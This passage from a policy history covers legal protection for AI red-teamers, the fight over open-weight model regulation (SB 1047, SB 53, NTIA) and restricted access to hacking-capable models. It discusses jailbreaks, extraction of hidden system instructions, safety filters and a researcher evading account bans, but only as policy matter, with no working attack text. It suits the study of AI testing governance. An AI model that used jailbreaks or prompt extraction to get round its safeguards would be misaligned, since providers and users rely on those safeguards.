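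The human-rights groups got closer to what they asked for than the talk of deleting the control suggested. The 2021 rule, like their joint comment, is strictest on sales to governments and loosest on ordinary security work. But nobody in the Bureau credited the groups with this design, and a former head of the same office might have reached it independently, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than the Bureau's list of objections.

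Success took more than six years, but the international negotiation took less than two. Wassenaar's members meet to approve changes once a year, and 40 other governments had to agree to reopen a text they had already accepted. The rest of the delay was in Washington. In October 2018 the Bureau adopted Wassenaar's 2017 list without these entries. Lichtenbaum and colleagues, one of whom had run export administration at Commerce, reported that officials were still deciding whether to seek further changes, issue a rule or ask for more comments.

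American researchers lost little from this second delay, because no US control on intrusion software was in force while they waited. Researchers in countries that had adopted the 2013 text had worked under it for about three years before Wassenaar changed it. The delay was worse for the dissidents the control was meant to protect, because until 2022 American companies could sell intrusion tools abroad without a licence under this control, although older rules on encryption and eavesdropping equipment covered some of them.

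## Legal protection for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

The copyright exemption that security researchers had won by 2021 suited someone who buys a device and looks for ways an attacker could break into it. In 2022 the Justice Department added a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But someone testing a hosted AI model uses it as the provider's customer and doesn't own it, and may also be looking for racial bias or copied artwork, which most people wouldn't call security flaws.

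A researcher who red-teams an AI system attacks it deliberately to see how it fails. To find out whether a chatbot will write phishing emails, she tries to make it write some, which breaks the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account. The company can then close the account or sue her.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts this way at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to protect them, but describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator imitated copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

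By the same account, OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so the main problem for testers was probably uncertainty. They stuck to milder attacks or shared their findings only with close contacts. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for this comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with their research, which leaves out anyone who gave up entirely. Many testers worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and had no account to lose, but tests on a downloaded model don't show how a hosted service behaves with its own filters in place.

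### Two promises

The paper appeared on 5 March 2024 alongside an open letter, and Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** A company would not sue or threaten anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the testing.
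- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account. It would let independent reviewers judge applications for research access, run an open appeals process, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

In return for legal protection, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stay out of other people's data.

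A criminal could claim to be a researcher to gain legal protection. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) therefore proposes judging people after the event by what they did rather than who they are. Someone who found a jailbreak and sold it would lose the protection. The paper also objects to Meta and Anthropic reserving "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith.

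Judging conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for suspending accounts, because a provider that sees someone extracting instructions for malware has to decide quickly whether to cut her off. The authors proposed that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. This is a form of vetted access run by outsiders, and it would help a lone researcher only if one of those bodies took her on. Companies that refused to share decisions about access could at least publish how they handled appeals.

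No company could promise immunity from criminal law. Some images are illegal to generate no matter who asks for them, so the authors wanted governments to provide their own guidance or protection.

More than 300 people, including academics, journalists, artists and lawyers, had signed the letter within weeks, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. Mearian also found executives from Hugging Face and Mozilla among the signatories.

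### What the companies changed

Before the letter came out, OpenAI read a draft of the paper and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear.

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) judged that few of the companies had kept the promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2024. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few offered concrete protection for safety research.

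Later company policies often covered only security research. IBM (2025) protects people looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", in nearly the same words as the Justice Department's 2022 policy. Some of those words, such as the requirement to avoid "any harm", had already appeared in the copyright exemption. That exemption, an earlier victory for researchers, had supplied a narrow template. To be protected, someone who found that an IBM model gave Black and white customers different loan advice would have to argue that bias is a security flaw.

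In June 2026 OpenAI was inviting outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and rewarding them through a bug bounty, and Anthropic had a programme for reporting jailbreaks. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement of authorisation and legal protection for AI testing and the most direct successor to the 2024 proposal. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it built on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's own safe harbour for security work. The new safe harbour covers unintended behaviour as well as break-ins, but it protects researchers only if the company whose model they test adopts it. HackerOne has a commercial interest in adoption because it sells the bounty programmes in which companies would use it.

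### The petition for an AI exemption

Researchers also tried the Copyright Office's rulemaking, which takes place every three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for breaking digital locks on generative AI models to study their biases. He filed no opening comment and did not appear at the hearing, and larger groups took over the argument: HackerOne, the firm OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection of security research) and a group of academics, some of whom had co-written the safe-harbour paper. Harley Geiger, who had criticised the 1998 exceptions while at Rapid7, spoke for the Council.

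These supporters made the request much broader. They wanted it to cover research on "trustworthiness", including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement, on any device that runs an AI system. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out three main objections from the other side, which consisted of an app developers' association, the bodies behind the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners:

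1. The exemption was too broad. Manufacturers were building AI into disc players, so it might let people break the locks on films.
2. Supporters had not identified a lock that they needed to break. Their real trouble was with the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office could not waive.
3. AI was new, legislators were already working on it, and a copyright rulemaking was the wrong place to make law about it.

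The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. The NTIA, which advises on these petitions, supported an exemption. It also wanted to drop the usual requirement that researchers own the device or have its operator's permission, because the operators were refusing permission.

### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She recommended refusing the exemption because she thought section 1201 was not preventing the research. She considered only hosted services, because supporters had shown no obstacle to testing open-weight models. On this point she quoted the safe-harbour paper, which reported that researchers liked Llama because nobody could close their accounts.

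Perlmutter then asked whether researchers could do the work if section 1201 did not apply. Midjourney, for example, could ban Southen with or without an exemption. He had finished his project without one by opening new accounts, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. She again quoted the safe-harbour paper's statement that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions".

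She also went through the measures that supporters had described as locks.

Hacking into a password system could violate section 1201 because the system controls access. But a banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with a valid password, and most district courts that had considered the matter held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention.

Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. They require the user to slow down, but not to supply a password or anything else. Researchers who space out their requests stay within the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to do this.

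Some safeguards are safety classifiers or simpler filters. Others are hidden instructions added to each conversation, or training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. Unlike a lock, which keeps people out until they supply something such as a key, these safeguards let everyone in and block some requests, imperfectly. Perlmutter cited a test of 200 requests in which a filtering toolkit blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful ones and 2 to 5% of the helpful ones. She thought that using a jailbreak prompt probably circumvents nothing, because the system processes it like any other prompt.

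The NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed with her about some jailbreaks. For example, it thought a researcher who tricked a model into revealing hidden instructions that the company had trained it to keep secret would be bypassing a technical protection on a copyrighted text.

The NTIA and Perlmutter also disagreed about how much evidence was needed to show that section 1201 deters research. The NTIA believed academics who said that the law deterred them in addition to the risk of losing their accounts. Perlmutter wanted an example of a project abandoned because of the law, and the record contained none. Abandoned projects are hard to find because they produce no papers. But the security researchers had met a similar demand in 2018 by returning with specific examples, and a sworn statement from one deterred researcher would have been a start.

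Perlmutter was also concerned that an exemption might imply that anyone who wrote jailbreak prompts without one was breaking the law. She thought the NTIA's version would have let people run costly tests on servers they had no right to use, which might lead companies to cut back free services.

The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in full on 25 October 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research. The Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the Office to confirm that common testing methods don't violate section 1201, called the result a partial win. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that researchers could now use the ruling to answer legal threats. It also notes that breaking encryption to study something other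 than security probably remains illegal, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies. The Justice Department was then exploring protection under that act for people who disclose AI flaws.

### The rulemaking due to end in 2027

Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to try again with better evidence. The next round opened in June 2026, and petitions were due on 24 August. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The existing exemption for security research is on course to be renewed unopposed.

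*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of the ten classes, on subjects such as captioning, video games, smart televisions and repair. None of the six concerns testing AI models. If the other four don't either, the next chance for an exemption would be the following round, which would take effect in 2030.

The October 2026 notice discusses AI in connection with training. Publishers had raised concerns about the exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit institutions unlock books and films for text and data mining. The Office replied that the exemption does allow these researchers to build AI training sets.

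Perlmutter is still in office. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order letting her stay while she and the government litigate over her removal, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*. She could still lose the post before another AI petition arrives, because the House passed a bill in June that would make the Register of Copyrights a presidential appointee, according to Techdirt.

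### Gains from companies and from governments

OpenAI's change in 2024 is the clearest case of influence, because it followed a specific request and came after OpenAI had read the draft. The change required little of OpenAI, which only widened a safe harbour it already had and can narrow it again at any time.

Companies cannot change the Copyright Office's reading of section 1201, but judges need not follow it. The Hacking Policy Council asked for this reading, and the NTIA contributed by asking the Register to comment on its own analysis of each technique. The DVD and Blu-ray bodies, rights holders that wanted to protect the law's enforcement, also helped to narrow it. They opposed the exemption by arguing that bypassing a model's safeguards gives nobody more access to a copyrighted work.

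The Justice Department's support had less influence than in the earlier rounds on security research, because a letter endorsing AI testing could not give Perlmutter power over a company's accounts. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that the researchers argued badly, though their record was thin.

Reforms in Europe have mostly dealt with traditional security research. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect such research, and a British minister said the same month that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers. The European Union has come closer to dealing with the accounts themselves. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits developers of the most capable models to give some independent evaluators free access, and to take no legal or technical action against them for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow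 certain rules. These terms are similar to those the 2024 letter requested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories still decide which evaluators to admit.

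## Campaigns over open-weight models, 2023 to 2025

Many of the people testing AI in 2023 and 2024 chose downloadable models such as Llama because no company could cut off their access. In those years, lawmakers considered rules that might have stopped companies from releasing the weights of their most capable models. Developers and academics who relied on open weights campaigned against the rules, often alongside investors and companies that had far more money and largely the same goal.

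### Licensing, liability and export controls

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that combined licensing with liability for companies whose models caused harm, and with export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries.

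These rules would burden open-weight models more than hosted ones. A hosted model's provider can monitor its users to satisfy a regulator and cut off a dangerous customer to limit its liability, but a company that has published its weights can do neither. An export control could rule out publication altogether, because anyone abroad can download a file from a public website. Daniel Bernstein faced this problem with his cipher in the 1990s.

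The facts behind the case for restriction are largely undisputed. Nobody can recall published weights, and NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adds that removing a model's safeguards takes far less money and skill than training one. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

NTIA also lists the benefits of open weights. They let academics and nonprofits that could never afford to train a large model look inside one, find its vulnerabilities and test defences, and they let small firms compete with the few companies that train the largest models. The dispute was over whether the dangers of any current or near-future model outweighed these benefits.

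### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter titled *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the day before a British summit on AI safety. The statement accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

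The statement collected 1,821 signatures, and the coalition behind it included researchers, companies and at least one investor from the start. Signatories included Bruce Schneier; Corynne McSherry of the EFF; Shayne Longpre, who later led the safe-harbour paper; and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and France's digital minister also signed.

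The statement's effect is hard to judge, because it contained no request to any particular official and its signatories admitted that they disagreed about how to release models. It cannot have caused that week's most favourable decision, because Biden's order, signed a day earlier, already required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights before anyone restricted them. The statement probably mattered more for bringing together people from Mozilla, EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which wrote a much more specific letter together the following year.

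### Marginal risk

The NTIA ran Biden's consultation, asking for comments in February 2024, receiving 332, and holding two public events. Meta, which published its model weights, and OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, both responded. In March a group including Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology, EleutherAI and the Computing Research Association urged the government to "exercise great caution" about regulating publication (Mozilla, 2024; APH Networks, *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models*).

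NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same kind.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond what models already published make possible.

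Suppose a company wants to publish a model that can explain how to make a toxin weapon. If a determined person could get the same explanation from a jailbroken closed model, a search engine or a model published last year, stopping the release would prevent little. If the new model could also correct the person's laboratory mistakes, and nothing else available could, the marginal risk would be large. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. It thought the effect on cyberattacks was unclear, since attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and that the most significant near-term risk was probably phishing.

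The test can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each of ten models is 10% more useful to an attacker than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the attacker about 2.6 times as capable ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$). NTIA said that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to release another. It also acknowledged that evidence of danger might appear only after a release, when the release could not be reversed. It proposed watching the leading closed models, because open ones were likely to match them within months or years.

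NTIA therefore advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds and prepare to act, but not to restrict open weights yet. It wrote that it had based the report largely on public input, and that commenters generally agreed with the marginal-risk approach. Academics had done much to develop that approach, which Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaders of the safe-harbour proposal, had set out with two dozen colleagues that February. Meta wanted the same result, though, so the comments show more about who shaped NTIA's reasoning than about who secured the outcome.

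### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was reading comments, the California legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that included penalties. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a model would have to

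- publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled;
- take reasonable care to prevent the model, or modified copies of it, from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- refrain from releasing the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

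The bill had its own version of the marginal-risk test, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The third duty is the one that worried people who used open weights. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes it. A criminal spends $200,000 fine-tuning a copy to remove its safeguards, then uses it to black out a city, causing $1 billion of damage. The criminal is not a "developer" under the bill, but the company could be liable if it had not taken reasonable care and its model had materially enabled the attack. California's Attorney General could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, which here would be $15 million. By contrast, a firm that spent $50 million fine-tuning the model, using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, would be the developer of a new covered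 model and have its own duties.

Few academics or start-ups would have come near these thresholds. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes their fear that companies like Meta would stop publishing weights to reduce their liability, leaving nothing to build on for anyone who couldn't afford to train a model from scratch. A supporter could answer that a company that can't show reasonable care against mass casualties shouldn't publish its weights. The bill's opponents rarely addressed this argument directly, and many argued instead that such dangers were speculative.

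### Letters on both sides

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known academic case against the bill. In *Fortune*, Li (2024) objected to holding developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee. According to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, she also feared that programmers would contribute less to open projects that someone could shut down with a "kill switch". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill's shutdown requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

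She had the better of the argument about liability. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, pointed out that a company can't track the changes people make to code it has published. He thought compliance would remain a significant burden even after Wiener had amended the bill, he said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*

Equally eminent academics supported SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that it created no licensing regime and let companies assess their own risks. Lawrence Lessig founded Creative Commons, whose chief executive had signed the Mozilla statement. In September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios'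 *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), although OpenAI itself opposed it.

The researchers who knew most about open-weight models gave officials contradictory advice. Officials had found it much easier to defer to security researchers on the export rule for intrusion software, because those researchers were nearly unanimous.

### What Wiener changed

Wiener amended SB 1047 several times. The table compares its main provisions in mid-2024 with the version the legislature passed in August.

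| | Mid-2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations | The same, and more than $10 million of computing |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly filing | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance |
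| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Penalties for breaking the safety rules | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

Open-source developers probably prompted the first change, the $10 million minimum. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors that the minimum was there to "further protect the open-source ecosystem". The shutdown change matters because the June committee summary had described a requirement covering any model, with the words about control applying only to modified copies. Complaints about a kill switch that spring therefore had some basis in the text, but they no longer did in August.

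The other changes are harder to attribute. On 8 August Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" and to limit the Division's discretion. He dropped the phrase and the Division a week later. But in July Anthropic had asked him to remove the Division, and *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener saying that the August amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns and built on earlier changes for the open-source community. The three groups had also wanted a broader definition of open-source AI, but the final text does not define it.

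Investors raised both valid and mistaken objections to the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) correctly objected that the bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. It also said that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the bill's limit of $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. But that limit counted only operations spent fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the firm had counted the operations used in the models' whole training.

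The firm's argument about growth was stronger. If training computation grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate it cited, a developer would go from $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations in about ten months. The firm also noted that several start-ups it funded had raised more than $100 million, so the cost threshold might not have protected them for long.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

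Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, because it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did not mention open weights. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

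Only the second reason resembles what the campaigners had said. The Stanford neuroscientist Surya Ganguli, for example, wrote "Regulate use cases" in his message to the governor. The first reason points toward a wider law than SB 1047, and nearly all of the bill's opponents would have hated such a law. The veto gave open-source developers the outcome they wanted, but the veto message contains little evidence that they persuaded Newsom.

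The *Open Letter* requesting the veto shows how mixed the opposition was. Only about 20 of its 228 entries list a university, and most of the others came from business. They include three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its crypto arm, and seven from Black Forest Labs, an image-model company in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. At least four people appear twice. LeCun, who had signed the Mozilla statement as a Meta employee, signed this letter as a professor at New York University.

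The investors had money and political access on their side. The start-up incubator Y Combinator had already organised a letter from more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. In *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) credits the firm with a "winning crusade". The bill's supporters also had wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, funded the Center for AI Safety, according to Fortune (2024).

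Academics, especially Li, gave the campaign an authority that it could not buy. Fortune (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, and the eight members of Congress who urged a veto in August sided with Li. According to Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, neither they nor Li, in her article, mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her start-up. That investment makes it hard to count her as an academic acting separately from the investors, though it doesn't make her argument wrong, and Lemley made a similar one without such backing.

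Some opponents also threatened to leave California. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, which builds on open models, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state, and compared the bill to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. This was a good reply to the companies, but it did little to address Governor Newsom's wish to keep them in the state. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

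Governor Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even without the letters from open-source developers, since OpenAI, Google, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce, Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco also opposed it. The developers had won the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but they lost it when he vetoed the bill.

### Federal policy in 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first export control on model weights. It was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mainly about AI chips. The rule would require a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. It included an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

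The Bureau exempted published weights, much as the State Department had exempted the printed edition of *Applied Cryptography* but not the disk. It also left out any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open one. Software firms in the 1990s had wanted this kind of allowance for foreign availability, but the munitions rules did not include one.

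Officials reasoned that the benefits of open publication currently outweighed its risks. NTIA, part of the same department, had reached much the same view six months earlier, so the researchers who commented in 2024 may have helped secure the exemption. They had little to do with the end of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework, which it said would stifle innovation and offend friendly countries. Chip makers such as Nvidia had fought the rule because it limited their sales.

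In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration went further and encouraged open-weight models. It left the decision to publish to each developer and promised to help academics and start-ups get computing power. More than 10,000 people and organisations had commented on the plan, but competition with China probably had more influence. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model in January, and the plan presented American open models as a way to set standards for the world. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, was also advising the White House on AI. The policy was not secure enough for supporters of open weights to stop campaigning, and they were signing letters again in July 2026.

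### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed experts, including Li and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, to advise on a replacement. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for a new bill, SB 53. The Senate had already passed an early version by 37 votes to none, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

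The law kept the $10^{26}$ threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish their safety frameworks, and all developers covered by the law must report serious incidents to the state. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. The law dropped the shutdown duty, the compulsory audits and the liability for modified copies, so a company can publish weights without being liable under this law for what others do with them.

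SB 53's whistleblower protection is the academics' clearest achievement in the three years, because the path from their advice to the law is documented. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that had also sponsored SB 1047, quoted the experts' report in a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 53. The experts had suggested protecting more kinds of reporting about AI risks and borrowing the idea of "good faith" from cybersecurity, where researchers had spent two decades getting officials to accept it. Encode noted that SB 53 lets employees take evidence of catastrophic risks to the authorities without retaliation. The protection covers only company employees, so an outside researcher who finds the same danger still depends on the developer's promise not to sue.

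## Vetted access to hacking-capable models, 2026

SB 53 left AI companies free to choose who could use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations. A week later OpenAI introduced a restricted model for security work. Both companies said they wanted to help defenders, so security practitioners began to argue about who counts as a defender.

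### Why the companies held the models back

Anthropic explained its decision on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme through which it granted access. Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write attacks that exploited them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

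Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block such uses. Logan Graham, who led its team for testing dangerous capabilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that rivals would have similar models in six to 18 months. The restriction therefore gave the owners of important software time to fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, shared among eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations. It gave another $4 million to foundations that support open-source software, the free, shared code inside most other programs. Maintainers of that code, many of them volunteers, could apply through a separate scheme.

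OpenAI had started vetting security users in February, when it announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). On 14 April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams through identity checks. The developer Simon Willison, who found the announcement hard to follow, reported that individuals had to photograph a government ID for the verification firm Persona (Willison, 2026).

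In practice, OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's than its stated principle suggests. Most people who passed the checks got fewer refusals from existing models, while OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Of the 17 participants OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or investment firms, and five were also Glasswing launch partners. But OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws, starting with four smaller security firms.

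### Responsible disclosure or favouritism

Bruce Schneier, whose book Phil Karn had asked to export in 1994, both supported and criticized Anthropic's decision in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He called the decision the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, and thought it sensible to let the largest vendors patch first. But he objected to a private company deciding alone which critical systems to defend first.

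Schneier's technical objection was that AI models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, but the 50 chosen organisations might have nobody who could do the same. He wanted structured access for academic researchers and specialists, independent audits, and compulsory publication of performance figures. He did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

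He also pointed out that Anthropic had published how often experts agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how many false alarms it raised. Without that number, outsiders could not judge how much skilled labour Mythos saved, or how dangerous it would be in unskilled hands.

A newsletter from the technology vendor HaystackID complained more bluntly about exclusion, saying that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepted that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warned that it set a precedent for less well-meaning companies. The think tank wanted governments to spend more on repairing weak systems than on guarding access.

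### Aisle's tests of smaller models

Schneier cited the security firm Aisle as evidence that Mythos might not be so far ahead. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the firm's tests. Aisle took one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the operating system FreeBSD, and extracted the function that contained it. It added a note on what the function does and asked each of eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess it in a single request. All eight found the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text).

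The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of eight models reproduced the whole chain of reasoning, and one that had judged the FreeBSD flaw perfectly called the OpenBSD code secure. None of the models devised Mythos's method of attacking FreeBSD, though several suggested other methods that Aisle did not test.

Aisle made the task much easier for the models by extracting the function for them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models also received detailed context and hints. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, whereas Mythos had searched the haystack. Fort had already said that the tests did not show that open models could find and exploit such a flaw unaided.

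False alarms were a bigger weakness. After a reader raised the issue, Aisle gave six models the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They found the flaw 18 times out of 18, but also reported a flaw in the repaired code 12 times out of 18. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. At those rates the models would report all 10 flaws along with

$$9{,}990 \times \tfrac{12}{18} = 6{,}660$$

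false alarms, so about one report in 667 would be real. Ordinary code should do better than this, because a repaired function still looks much like the flawed one. One model made no mistakes, though three runs are too few to rely on.

Fort answers that Aisle's full system narrows the search and checks the results. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three publicly catalogued FreeBSD flaws each for Aisle and Anthropic in the same release cycle. Aisle sells that system, so it benefits if readers conclude that the engineering around a model matters more than the model. But the public record supports the claim that a specialist firm could compete without Mythos.

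If cheaper models can find most of the same flaws, withholding Mythos protects the public less than Anthropic hoped, but outsiders also lose less by not having it. The loss falls mainly on people without engineers like Aisle's, such as a volunteer maintaining a small library.

### Private requests for admission

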